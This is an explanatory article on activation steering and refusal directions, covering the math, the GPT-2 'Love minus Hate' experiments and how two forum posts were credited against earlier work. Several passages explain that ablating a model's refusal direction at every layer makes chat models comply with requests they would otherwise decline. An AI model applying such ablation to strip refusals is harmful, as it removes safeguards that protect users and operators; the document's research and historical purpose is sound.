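# How two forum posts, on activation steering and on refusal directions, were cited and credited in representation engineering research

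## What are activation steering, refusal directions and the forums where they were posted?

Activation steering is a way of changing what a language model writes without retraining it or changing the prompt. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it a piece at a time. While the model runs, a researcher adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. A refusal direction is a pattern in a chat model's activations that governs whether it declines a request. Removing the pattern makes the model answer requests it would have declined, and adding it makes the model decline harmless ones.

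Two forum posts did a lot to popularise these ideas. In May 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues published *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*, which used such additions to push the text of GPT-2-XL, a model OpenAI released in 2019, towards a chosen topic or mood. On 27 April 2024 Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that one direction controls refusal in a range of openly available chat models. Both posts became papers, and later work on steering cites both widely. Both also drew complaints that they gave too little credit to related earlier work by academic researchers.

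Several of the terms have nearly the same meaning. Turner's group called their approach activation engineering, which many people now call activation steering. In October 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues introduced the term "representation engineering", or RepE, for reading and controlling concepts in a model's internal representations. People have since come to use that term for the whole line of work, as Wehner and colleagues (2025) do in their survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*.

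### The residual stream

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts with a list of numbers for each token. In GPT-2-XL the list has 1,600 entries. The model then runs these lists through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2-XL. A layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes something from the list and adds the result on:

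$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(\text{norm}(x))$

$x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(x))$

Here $x$ is the list at one token position, and this running total is called the residual stream. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, the MLP (a small neural network) works on each position separately, and norm rescales the list to a standard size before each of these steps. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

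Each layer only adds to the running total, so a vector that a researcher adds after layer 6 becomes part of that total just as if layer 6 had produced it. It stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it, which is why such a crude intervention can work.

In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues roughly describe what the residual stream holds at different layers. In the early layers, it holds simple information about individual tokens. In the middle layers, the model computes more abstract features, such as that the text is a dangerous request. Towards the end, the model converts this information into a choice of output tokens.

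### A direction, in two numbers instead of 1,600

Suppose a model kept only two numbers per position. A researcher runs it on three harmful and three harmless instructions and writes down the activation at the last token of each, after some fixed layer:

- harmful: (4, 5), (6, 5), (5, 8)
- harmless: (1, 1), (3, 2), (2, 3)

On a plot, the harmful instructions lie above and to the right of the harmless ones. The average harmful activation is (5, 6) and the average harmless one is (2, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 4), the *difference in means*. Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), which shows only where the vector points.

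Multiplying an activation's first number by 0.6 and its second by 0.8, then adding the results, gives its projection, which measures how far it lies along the direction. The harmless instructions have projections of 1.4, 3.4 and 3.6, and the harmful ones 6.4, 7.6 and 9.4, so a cut-off at 5 sorts all six correctly. When researchers say that a concept "is a direction", they mean roughly that how strongly the concept is present corresponds to how far the activation lies along one line, and that movement at right angles to that line makes no difference. That real models work this way is a hypothesis, and it could hold for some concepts and fail for others.

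Arditi and colleagues extracted their refusal direction this way, from real harmful and harmless instructions. They took a candidate from every layer and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of harmful instructions.

The least demanding way to get a vector uses a single pair of inputs. Turner's group called their version Activation Addition. The forum post *ActAdd*, which announced the paper version, describes it as taking the difference between the activations that two prompts produce, with no gradient descent and no training data beyond the pair. One of their pairs was "Love" minus "Hate". In the toy example, pairing (6, 5) with (1, 1) gives (5, 4), while pairing (4, 5) with (3, 2) gives (1, 3). These point in different directions because two instructions never differ only in how harmful they are. The remaining pair, (5, 8) and (2, 3), gives (3, 5), and the average of the three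 differences is (3, 4) again. Averaging over pairs therefore gives the same result as taking the difference in means, and both remove some of the accidental differences. Rimsky and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their method, CAA, on averages over many contrasting pairs.

A more laborious method is optimization, where the researcher starts with some vector and an algorithm such as gradient descent repeatedly adjusts it until the model produces the desired output. The difference between this and computing a vector by subtraction matters a good deal for what Turner's group claimed as new.

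### Adding the vector, and taking it out

Suppose a new harmless instruction has activation (2, 1). Its projection is 2.0, well inside the harmless range. Adding the steering vector (3, 4) changes the activation to (5, 5) and raises the projection to 7.0. The component at right angles to the steering vector, measured along (−0.8, 0.6), stays at −1.0. From this layer on, the model computes with an activation that resembles those of harmful instructions. If refusal depends on the projection, the model will refuse the harmless request. Subtracting (3, 4) from a harmful instruction's activation does the reverse.

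Researchers multiply the vector by a coefficient, which they tune because the output becomes incoherent if it is too large. In the example, adding twice the vector gives an activation of (8, 9), whose projection of 12 is larger than any recorded. With a coefficient of 100, the activation becomes (302, 401). Once the next layer has rescaled it to length 1, it is about (0.60, 0.80), which is the direction of the vector itself, and almost nothing of the original instruction remains. Real normalisation is a little more complicated, but the effect is similar.

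Li and colleagues (2023) found a milder form of the problem in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They shifted the activations of a limited number of attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) in directions associated with true statements, and found that stronger shifts made the model more truthful but less helpful. Arditi and colleagues based the size of the shift on data, setting each harmless prompt's projection to the average they measured on harmful prompts. In the toy example, that average is 7.8.

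Removing a direction, which researchers call ablation, uses a slightly different formula, $x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$, where $r$ is the direction. It subtracts each activation's own projection along the direction, so the amount removed varies between activations. For example, the activation (5, 5) has projection 7.0, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero. Arditi and colleagues applied this to everything that any component of the model adds to the residual stream, at every layer and token, so that the direction could not build up again. To induce refusal, they needed to add the direction at only one layer.

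A "refusal" direction may not represent refusal itself. In the toy example, as in a real chat model, the harmful instructions are also the ones the model refuses, so a difference between the two groups cannot by itself separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues used the name for convenience and allowed that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person could name. There may also be several such directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along four directions produced refusals in different styles.

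### Forum posts, preprints and conference papers

LessWrong is a group blog that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, originally to discuss how to reason better. It became the main meeting place of the rationalist community, many of whose members worry about the dangers of advanced AI. The Alignment Forum is a narrower sister site for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Anyone can read it, but only members can post there directly, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Readers vote and comment on posts, and Turner's post has more than 400 points and close to 100 comments. The refusal post was also released in audio by The Nonlinear Library, a podcast whose makers say they draw on "the best writing from the Rationalist and EA communities". EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the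 most good.

Some researchers worked on more than one of these projects. Turner is also an author of the CAA paper. Arditi and colleagues did their work under the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda in ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for alignment researchers. They thanked Nina Rimsky, who led the CAA paper, for reviewing their post, and she then became a co-author of their paper under the name Nina Panickssery.

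Anyone with an account can publish a post, at any length and in any format, and can change it afterwards. A preprint is the next step up in formality, and is usually posted on arXiv, an online repository where most machine learning papers first appear. Moderators there check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but nobody peer reviews it. arXiv also keeps a permanent record of each version. The CAA preprint went through four versions between 9 December 2023 and 5 July 2024, each with a number and a timestamp, so readers can see what it contained on a given day. Readers of a forum post depend on its authors to flag changes, as Arditi and colleagues did with one dated note about an added section and another linking to the finished paper.

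In machine learning, conferences matter more than journals. Anonymous reviewers read each submission and can reject it or ask for changes, which takes months. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), the CAA paper, came out as a preprint in December 2023 and appeared the following August in the proceedings of ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. Arditi and colleagues had described their refusal post as a preview of a paper, and the preprint, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), followed on 17 June 2024. They also presented the work at a workshop of the ICML conference that year, and the full paper came out at NeurIPS 2024, one of the field's largest conferences.

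Some researchers publish the paper before the forum post. Li and colleagues put *Inference-Time Intervention* on arXiv on 6 June 2023 and announced it on the Alignment Forum on 11 June. Academics usually write a forum post to advertise a paper. Turner's group made the post the main publication, and people in a reading group at Google DeepMind were confused that it was not on arXiv.

### Related work, and why dates matter

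Academic papers normally have a "Related work" section, which lists earlier research and separates it from what the paper adds. Papers give much of the credit for ideas there, since a citation shows readers whose idea something was, and universities and companies consider citations when hiring. Reviewers read the section closely, and missing references are one of their most common complaints.

A forum post has no reviewers, so its writers decide whether to include a related-work section. The refusal post went up on 27 April 2024 without one. Commenters objected, and by the next day Arditi and colleagues had added one to separate their own contribution from what was already established. Credit on the forums can also be more generous than in papers. A follow-up to *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* lists open problems for others to take up. One is why too large a coefficient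 breaks the model, a question the post credits by name to a forum user, Thomas Kwa.

Dates matter because the first person to publish a result normally gets the credit. When two groups publish within a few weeks of each other, researchers conventionally treat their work as concurrent, so each cites the other if it can and neither claims priority. That works well if everyone agrees on when something was published, but it is unclear whether a forum post counts as publication. Turner's group was first by some weeks if its May 2023 post counts, but Li and colleagues were first by more than two months if only preprints do, because the ActAdd preprint dates from August 2023. Someone who searches only the academic literature might reasonably miss the May post.

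Later authors also get dates wrong. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites the refusal paper as "Arditi et al. (2022)", which would put it before Turner's post. Nanda has written that he often meets people who incorrectly believe the refusal paper introduced steering vectors. The works first appeared in this order:

| First appeared | Work | Form |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* | Forum post |
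| 6 June 2023 | *Inference-Time Intervention* | Preprint; later at NeurIPS 2023 |
| August 2023 | ActAdd, the paper version of the GPT-2 post | Preprint |
| 2 October 2023 | Representation engineering (RepE), Zou and colleagues | Preprint |
| 9 December 2023 | Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), Rimsky and colleagues | Preprint; later at ACL 2024 |
| 27 April 2024 | Refusal post, Arditi and colleagues | Forum post |
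| 17 June 2024 | Refusal preprint, Arditi and colleagues | Preprint |
| December 2024 | Refusal paper, Arditi and colleagues | Conference paper, NeurIPS 2024 |

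## What did the GPT-2 post show, and what did it claim was new?

The GPT-2 post grew out of experiments on a much smaller network that moves a mouse through mazes towards cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained a range of these networks, and Turner and his collaborators picked one with about 3.5 million parameters, compared with GPT-2-XL's 1.5 billion. They ran it on a maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector about halfway through the network's computation, the mouse behaved roughly as if the cheese were not there. They also made a "top-right vector" from a maze with and without an extended path to the top-right corner, and adding it drew the mouse to that corner. Adding the cheese vector did little, as did subtracting the top-right vector. A vector from one maze often worked in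 others, and the group could use both vectors at once.

The group's forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* described this as algebraically modifying the network's goals without retraining it. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues published the results in October 2023 as a paper of the same name. Turner conjectured that such simple additions could also change alignment-relevant properties of other models. GPT-2-XL was the first language model on which the group reported trying the method.

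### The "wedding" vector, step by step

Turner's group explained the method with a simplified example in which the residual stream holds one number at each token position instead of 1,600. The goal is to make GPT-2-XL mention weddings when it continues the text "I love dogs".

1. Run the model on a separate prompt, " wedding". This gives two positions, because GPT-2's software puts a marker at the start of every text.
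2. Store the residual stream at both positions just before layer 6. In the toy version the two values are −10 and 36, and these are the steering vector.
3. Run the model on "I love dogs", which has four positions (the marker and three words), and pause just before layer 6. The toy values there are −10, 20, 35 and 5.
4. Multiply the steering vector by a coefficient and add it, starting from the first position. With a coefficient of 1 the values become −20, 56, 35 and 5. With a coefficient of 2 they become −30, 92, 35 and 5.
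5. Let layer 6 and all the later layers run as usual.

The marker has the value −10 in both runs because each position receives information only from earlier positions, and nothing comes before the marker.

The researcher chooses an extra prompt, a coefficient and a layer, and can try a new combination in minutes. Turner's group pointed out that ordinary prompting is a special case of this method, because running a prompt is the same as adding its activations before layer 0, with a coefficient of 1, to otherwise empty residual streams. Unlike prompting, the method can also add a word's activations with a coefficient of 5 or -1, or add them at layer 20.

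### Why "Love" came with "Hate"

The group's best-known vector is "Love" minus "Hate", which they added before layer 6 with a coefficient of +5. When prompted with "I hate you because", the unmodified model called the person a coward. With the vector added, it called them wonderful and talked about wanting to be with them.

They subtracted "Hate" because adding "Love" alone, before layer 6 with a coefficient of +10, did not produce loving completions. Even subtracting a blank space helped, and they found that adding one prompt and subtracting another did less damage to the model's general abilities than adding one alone.

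A likely reason is that activations for different prompts have a lot in common. Suppose "Love" has the activation (20, 3) and "Hate" has (20, −3), where the first number is shared by nearly every prompt and the second runs from hateful to loving. Multiplying "Love" by five gives (100, 15), which is mostly the shared part, whereas multiplying the difference between the two by five gives (0, 30), which has none of it. Turner's group suggested a version of this explanation in a footnote, but added that it could not be strictly true.

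The paired prompts also need to have the same number of tokens. GPT-2 encodes "Love" as one token but "Hate" as two, "H" and "ate", so without padding, the subtraction would remove five times the activation for "ate" at a position where "Love" has no token to offset it. The group padded "Love" with a space to make the lengths match. The marker is the same in both prompts and cancels out, so the vector changes only the positions of "I" and "hate" in the opening.

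One commenter doubted that pairing was necessary and asked for evidence. The commenter suspected that the shared part was a constant bias, which TransformerLens, the software library the group had used, already removed. The commenter ran a blind test, rating completions without knowing which vector had produced them. "Love" alone was rated more loving 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" 12 times, and each was rated more coherent 13 times. These results don't suggest that the pair was better, but they are weak evidence because they come from one person and chance alone would often produce a 15 to 12 split. The test also used a coefficient of 5 for both vectors, whereas the failure in the post occurred at 10.

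Turner's group replied that pairs had done better early in their testing, that this evidence had probably not come from "Love" and "Hate", and that they had no experiment ready to cite. They also explained that the library adjusts the weights without changing the model's output, and the commenter accepted that the theory about the library was wrong. The evidence that pairing was needed was therefore a working impression from a few vectors and one published example of failure without pairing.

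### The demonstrations, and how the group chose them

The post has sixteen numbered demonstrations and variations, among them several failures. The table gives a sample.

| Steering vector | Before layer | Coefficient | Opening text | GPT-2-XL's continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Intent to praise" − "Intent to hurt" | 6 | +15 | I want to kill you because | Praise for the person's acting |
| "Bush did 9/11 because" − spaces | 23 | +1 | Barack Obama was born in | A secret CIA prison |
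| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" − "The Eiffel Tower is in France" | 24 | +10 | To see the eiffel tower, people flock to | The Vatican; Florence; the French Quarter of New Orleans |
| "Dragons live in Berkeley" − "People live in Berkeley" | 15 | +4 | Thanks for asking about that | A move to Berkeley and a large dragon collection |
| "Je m'appelle" − "My name is" | 6 | +5 | I want to kill you because | English nonsense about a mare and a donkey |
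| A rule to follow "goose" with a special phrase − "I can say goose" | 10 | +7 | A sentence about New York's birds | Garbled text without the phrase |

The group disclosed that they had selected the examples. For most, they generated three completions and printed the best. For the comparison at the top of the post, where "I hate you because" leads to a declaration of love, they picked the best of thirty. They wanted something striking without jarring profanity, and wrote that three would have been enough if they had allowed swearing. Readers are most likely to remember that example, but it is the least informative about what the method usually does. The group also released a notebook that reproduces the full results.

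### Measuring the effect on weddings and on everything else

The group also measured perplexity, because hand-picked completions cannot show whether a vector has the intended effect without breaking the model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and it is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that come next. A good wedding vector should lower perplexity on text about weddings and leave it unchanged on other text.

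They had GPT-4 summarize trends in the wedding industry and in shipping, and split both summaries into sentences. Then they ran GPT-2-XL on each sentence with and without the vector " weddings" minus a space, testing the addition before each of the 48 layers. Adding the vector before any layer except layer 0 lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences. Adding it before layer 9 or earlier also raised perplexity on the shipping sentences, so the model was getting worse at other subjects. Between layers 10 and 17, the vector lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences without raising it on the shipping sentences. Perplexity on an encyclopedia description of Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread followed the same pattern across layers as perplexity on the shipping sentences.

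The range of safe coefficients was narrow. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to damage the model, and several demonstrations used larger ones. The group conceded that some of those had probably made the model worse.

They then compared the vector with putting the word "weddings" at the start of each sentence. In the figures below, a value under 1 means the model predicted the text better than it did without any change.

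| | Adding the vector (layer 16, coefficient +1) | Putting the word in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The vector and the extra word did about equally well on text about weddings, but the extra word made the model clearly worse on unrelated text and the vector did not. The group noted that nobody who wanted a model to talk about weddings would prompt it with that one word, so the test does not show that steering beats good prompting. They ran it to find out whether adding a vector is equivalent to adding an extra word to the text, and found that it is not.

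A second test tried a vector made from " worst" on 100 negative, 100 neutral and 100 positive reviews of a Las Vegas buffet. As intended, the vector improved the model's predictions most on the negative reviews and least on the positive ones. But from layer 4 onwards it improved predictions on all three kinds of review, so it was less precise than the wedding vector.

Both tests concern topic words and the tone of reviews. The post has no comparable figures for the "Love" minus "Hate" vector or the conspiracy vector. The group wrote that they had also collected word counts, ratings by ChatGPT and blind ratings by people, and that these agreed with the other results, but they left them out for simplicity.

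### Random vectors and transplanted ones

To test whether any large disturbance would change GPT-2-XL's writing the way adding "Anger" minus "Calm" did, the group added a random vector of the same length in the same place. At a coefficient of 1, the text looked normal. At the strength of the +10 anger vector, the output changed and the model began to refer to Shrek with female pronouns, but the text was about as coherent as before. Over dozens of prompts, the random vector changed the model's next-word probabilities more than the anger vector did, which the group took as a sign that the anger vector was better targeted.

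The model still writes sentences, which is surprising given the size of the added vector. At layer 20, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector is about as long as the activations it is added to, so with a coefficient of +10 it is nearly ten times as long. The group roughly estimates that the vector then makes up ten elevenths of the next layer's input at those positions.

The group also tested whether the vector only carries the word "Anger" into the middle of the model. They took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" (the lists of numbers that the two tokens start with), added it at layer 20 and saw no increase in anger. When they took the vector from just before layer 2 and added it at layer 20, the completions swung between insults and calling the person nice. Scaling that vector up by about 2.9, to match the length of the layer-20 vector, strengthened its effect, but it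 still worked less well. So layers 2 to 19 had added something to the vector that mattered, beyond the identity of the word.

The group could not explain some results. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked at layer 20, while " anger" minus "calm" had little effect, although the second vector was not unusually short. Turner had estimated a 75% chance that keeping only part of the wedding vector's 1,600 numbers would ruin it, but on one prompt the first 1,120 numbers produced more wedding words than all 1,600. The anger vector still gave readable text at a coefficient of 2,000, but a vector made from "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation ruined the output at 100. A commenter suggested that these two sentences are close in meaning, because a person who announces that they do not constantly talk about weddings sounds like someone who does, so their difference might not represent anything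 natural.

### The French vector

The group spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL speak French and did not find one. A commenter then got a smaller model, GPT-2-small, to begin switching to French partway through an English text, using what they called "an even dumber approach". They took three random Wikipedia sentences with French translations and made a series of hybrids from each, every one starting in English and switching to French at a different phrase boundary. For each hybrid, they added its activations and subtracted those of the English original, applying all of these additions together.

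Turner tried the same additions in GPT-2-XL. Made before layer 6, they scattered stray French words through the text. Made before layer 16, they tended to make the model mention French, and before layer 20, they made it switch quickly to French. The French was gibberish, but neither model could write proper French without steering either. Turner noticed that the 56 additions together swamped the original activations, which made him more sceptical of the approach. He still called it very promising, but said that nobody had yet shown a model switching to fluent, coherent French.

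The commenter had in effect averaged over many pairs, as Contrastive Activation Addition later did, and used a large coefficient. Turner's group had said in a footnote that it had not tried averaging.

### What the group claimed as new

Near the top of the post, Turner's group said that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to the residual stream, but claimed to be "the first to do so without using machine optimization", such as SGD (stochastic gradient descent). The claim does not cover image models, where researchers had been subtracting averages for years to make vectors that add a smile to a face. The group described some of that work in a literature review at the end of the post.

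They gave two reasons why it matters how the vector is found. The first is speed, since running two prompts takes seconds, while an optimizer needs a target and many steps. The second is that a successful vector is better evidence about the model if it was found by subtraction. An optimizer searches for whatever numbers produce the desired output, so it could succeed by finding something odd that has no other role in the model. Subtraction involves no search, so if "Love" minus "Hate" makes text more loving across many prompts, the model was probably already representing something like that contrast as a direction. The second reason seems more important to me, although a few successful vectors among several failures are not enough to show that models represent most concepts this way.

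The post's conclusion was more loosely worded, calling activation additions "a brand new way to interact with language models", which a reader could easily take as a claim to have invented steering. In the comments, some readers objected to language of this kind and to the post's comparison with related work.

### Names, contributions and a citation to copy

The group wrote that they had coined the phrase "activation engineering", which they meant to cover more than activation addition, such as switching off the output of an attention head. By that definition, removing a refusal direction would count too. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) turned the post into a paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They introduced the phrase in the abstract and cited a 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues for the term "steering vector".

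The group had earlier called the technique "algebraic value editing". The name suited their maze experiments, which they thought of as editing a network's goals. Thomas Kwa objected in the comments that the name was pretentious, because nobody knows what a model's values are or whether the technique edits them. Turner replied that he had been phasing it out for that reason. By then it remained only in the name of the code repository and in some prediction markets on whether the technique would work. According to a note dated 21 June 2023, the group no longer uses the name.

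According to the post, Turner had the idea for activation additions, led the team, designed many of the experiments and wrote much of the text. Monte MacDiarmid wrote code and produced the quantitative results, and David Udell wrote and edited much of the post and generated the sample completions. Lisa Thiergart proposed and tested adding the vector at different positions along the prompt. Ulisse Mini handled infrastructure and ran experiments on a larger model, Vicuna 13B, but these were not included in the post. The acknowledgements include Neel Nanda and Kwa, among others.

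Below that is a ready-made citation for researchers to paste into their reference lists. It describes the post as an article and gives "AI Alignment Forum" as the journal, so the post looks much like a journal paper in a bibliography. Turner's website has a copy of the post with a second citation, which names no journal and links to the website. Counting the preprint, there are at least three ways to cite the work, and an index that matches references by title or venue may list them as separate works. Turner later commented that both the maze work and the GPT-2 work were "under-cited/-credited" in the growing field of activation engineering. He asked people to cite them where appropriate and pasted in the citations for the two preprints.

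## Who had done similar things, and did the GPT-2 post's claim of novelty stand?

Turner's group claimed to be the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to its residual stream without using machine optimization to find them. An earlier method would refute this only if it worked on a language model, added its vector while the model was running, and found the vector without optimization. Several older methods meet two of these conditions. The post's conclusion also describes a brand new way to interact with language models, and many more earlier methods count against that looser claim.

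### Arithmetic on words and faces

In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues published *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They had trained simple networks, of the kind now known as word2vec, to predict words from their context. Training gives every word a list of numbers, its embedding, and the differences between embeddings turned out to carry meaning:

$\text{embed(queen)} \approx \text{embed(king)} + \text{embed(woman)} - \text{embed(man)}$

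Capitals behave the same way. Adding "Madrid" minus "Spain" to "France" gives a point near "Paris". Turner's group called this word2vec arithmetic the most obvious and famous related work, and "woman" minus "man" is the same sort of object as "Love" minus "Hate". But a word2vec researcher looks up the word closest to the resulting point, while in GPT-2-XL the vector is added partway through the model's computation. If it is added before layer 6, another 42 layers process the result.

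Work on image generators is more closely related. Larsen and colleagues (2015) used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from the list. They found directions among those numbers that corresponded to visual attributes. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, built on this to make a "smile vector". He computed it as a difference in means, without any search, by subtracting the average list for the other faces from the average list for smiling faces. Adding the vector to a new face's list before rebuilding makes the face smile, a larger coefficient makes it smile more, and subtracting the vector removes the smile.

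White also ran into a problem that still affects the method. In his dataset of celebrity photographs, women were much more likely to be smiling than men, so subtracting the average for unsmiling faces from the average for smiling ones gave a vector that also made faces less masculine. White dealt with this by balancing the two groups so that each had the same mix of men and women. Turner took this as evidence that steering can be narrowly targeted if the wanted property is the only consistent difference between the two sides. A single pair of prompts can't be balanced this way, so any other difference between "Love" and "Hate" also goes into the vector.

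Two other earlier works also came close to what the GPT-2 post did. *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* (2016) made faces look older, or added glasses or a smile, by moving in straight lines through the internal features of an image network already trained for another task. Gabriel Goh (2017) found meaningful directions in both image and language models, including a "count" direction that controlled whether a generated sentence was about one airplane or a group of them. Goh was therefore steering generated text six years before the GPT-2 post, although he found his directions by numerical matrix decomposition, and Turner could not tell from the write-up whether Goh was adding new vectors or rescaling existing ones.

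The post's claim of novelty stands against these related methods mainly because it specifies a "language model". The group's later paper relied partly on a less convincing distinction. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) cited word2vec and the smile vector together and said that their own work differs because it computes its vectors with forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) instead of learning them with backward passes (the step that training uses to adjust numbers). This distinguishes their method from a steering vector found by search, but not from White's smile vector, which also came from running a trained network on examples and subtracting. The paper's other distinction, that it works on the activations inside a language model, is more convincing.

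### Vectors that a search finds

The post named Subramani and colleagues (2022) as its most closely related work and called their results "highly similar to ours in many ways". They worked with GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters, and their method ran as follows:

1. Pick a target sentence, such as "I love dogs".
2. Start with a random vector of the same length as the residual stream.
3. Add it to the model's activations, see how probable the model makes the target sentence, and use gradient descent to adjust the vector so that the sentence becomes more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed.
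4. Repeat until adding the vector makes the model produce the sentence.

The vectors recovered their sentences almost perfectly. Subramani and colleagues could also change the sentiment of a text by adding and subtracting steering vectors. When they repeated the search for one sentence from different random starts, they found different vectors, but the average of these vectors still produced the sentence. Turner's group read this as a sign that GPT-2-small represents such things linearly.

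Subramani and colleagues therefore met two of the three conditions, and they even subtracted one vector from another. They did not meet the remaining condition, because they had to search for each vector. They also added one vector either at the first position or at all of them, whereas the GPT-2 post usually added a different vector at each of the first few positions. This difference looks minor, since it follows from using the activations of a prompt with several tokens.

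Hernandez and colleagues (2023) changed what GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, treated as fact by adding a vector at a single token position. They also found their vectors by optimization and left the weights unchanged. *Plug and Play Language Models*, by Dathathri and colleagues (2020), describes an earlier method that trains a separate classifier to recognise a quality such as positive sentiment. During generation, the method shifts the model's stored activations in the direction that raises the classifier's score for that quality. Given a prompt about a dog that had died, the steered model wrote warmly about the dog. "Soft prompts" are slightly less similar. An optimizer finds a few embedding vectors that correspond to no real words, and the researcher puts them in front of the text as if they were tokens.

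Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda used linear probes, simple classifiers that separate groups of activations with a straight boundary. For every square on the board, a probe had learned separate directions for "black", "white" and "blank". Subtracting the white direction from the black one gave a direction for the colour of the piece on that square. When Nanda pushed the activations along it, as though the piece had changed colour, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Changing two squares at once worked less reliably. These interventions add vectors to a transformer's residual stream, but the directions came from trained probes, and the model handles only Othello moves, not natural language.

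### Task arithmetic

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, by Ilharco and colleagues, appeared in December 2022. Its method, which caused most of the trouble in the comments, changes a model's weights rather than its activations. A researcher first fine-tunes a trained model, meaning that they train it further on examples of some task. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives a "task vector", which the researcher can add to the original weights or subtract from them.

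If a model had only two weights, 0.5 and 2.0, and fine-tuning it on toxic text changed them to 0.7 and 1.6, the task vector would be the difference, (0.2, −0.4). Subtracting this vector from the original weights would give 0.3 and 2.4, which is meant to make the model's text less toxic than the original's. Ilharco and colleagues compared this and other uses of task vectors with ordinary fine-tuning.

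For GPT-2-XL, a task vector would have about 1.5 billion numbers and need a round of training. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector changes only 3,200 numbers, 1,600 at each of two positions, and needs two short runs of the model. But both methods subtract one state of a model from another and multiply the difference by a coefficient, and both sometimes allow several differences to be added together. Turner's group called task arithmetic a "dual" version of their technique, which seems about right.

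### The closest calls

The work of Merullo and colleagues (2023) comes closer to refuting the claim than any of the methods above. They found that when a language model names the capital of Poland, it first represents "Poland" in the residual stream, and a small neural network in layer 19 then adds a vector that converts Poland into Warsaw. They read this vector off the model's own run, without searching for it. When they added it to the residual stream in an unrelated context, it changed the output by turning China into Beijing.

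The GPT-2 post lists the work of Merullo and colleagues as parallel work. If that is right, neither group can claim to have been first by much. Merullo and colleagues wanted to explain how a model recalls facts, and they had to find the component responsible before they could reuse its vector. Turner's group offered a method that anyone could apply to a pair of prompts without knowing what each component did, and that contribution is easier to defend than a claim to being first.

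A commenter on the post pointed to their own 2022 paper as another possible precedent. It built a "type vector" from words in a model's vocabulary to indicate the expected type of answer, and the commenter had also tried this on text generation. This sounds like steering without a search, a year before the post. But the comment is short and doesn't say where in the model the vector was added, so it can't settle whether the post's claim of novelty stands.

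Li and colleagues published *Inference-Time Intervention* a few weeks after the post. They trained a linear probe on each attention head to tell true statements from false ones, and selected the heads with the most accurate probes. At each token the model generated, they shifted those heads' outputs in the direction of the average difference between their outputs on true and false statements. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

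Turner and colleagues described this as similar, independent work by Li and colleagues. They pointed out that it needed labelled data, "some prior optimization" to choose the heads, and dozens to hundreds of examples, while their own method needed as few as two. These distinctions are fair, but Li and colleagues also measured a large gain on a standard benchmark, while the GPT-2 post reported predictions on wedding sentences and restaurant reviews. Li and colleagues used optimization to choose where to add the vector, but computed the vector itself from averages. Whether that counts as finding the vector "without using machine optimization" depends on how strictly one reads the phrase.

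The table sets each relative against the conditions in the claim.

| Work | What it adds a vector to | How it gets the vector | Why it does not refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (2013) | Word embeddings | Subtraction | No model runs on the result |
| Smile vectors (2015–16) | An image's compressed representation | Difference in means | Not a language model |
| Subramani and colleagues (2022) | Activations in GPT-2-small | Gradient descent for each vector | Uses optimization |
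| Task arithmetic (2022) | A model's weights | Fine-tuning, then subtraction | Uses optimization and changes the weights |
| Hernandez and colleagues (2023) | Activations in GPT-J | Optimization | Uses optimization |
| Nanda on Othello-GPT | Activations in a game-playing transformer | Trained probes | Uses optimization |
| Merullo and colleagues (2023) | Activations in a language model | Read off from one run | Parallel work, by the post's account |
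| Li and colleagues (June 2023) | Outputs of chosen attention heads | Average difference, with probes choosing the heads | Appeared later |

The claim holds as the group worded it, but only with every qualification in the sentence. White would have priority if the claim were not limited to a "language model", and Subramani and colleagues would if it did not include "without using machine optimization".

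### Dan H's complaint about related work

The dispute in the comments began when Dan H, who later co-wrote the representation engineering paper, asked whether posts of this kind could have more thorough related-work sections. He said that empirical papers usually mention ten or more works. He had looked for a discussion of task arithmetic, assumed there was none, and many minutes later found one sentence about it in a footnote.

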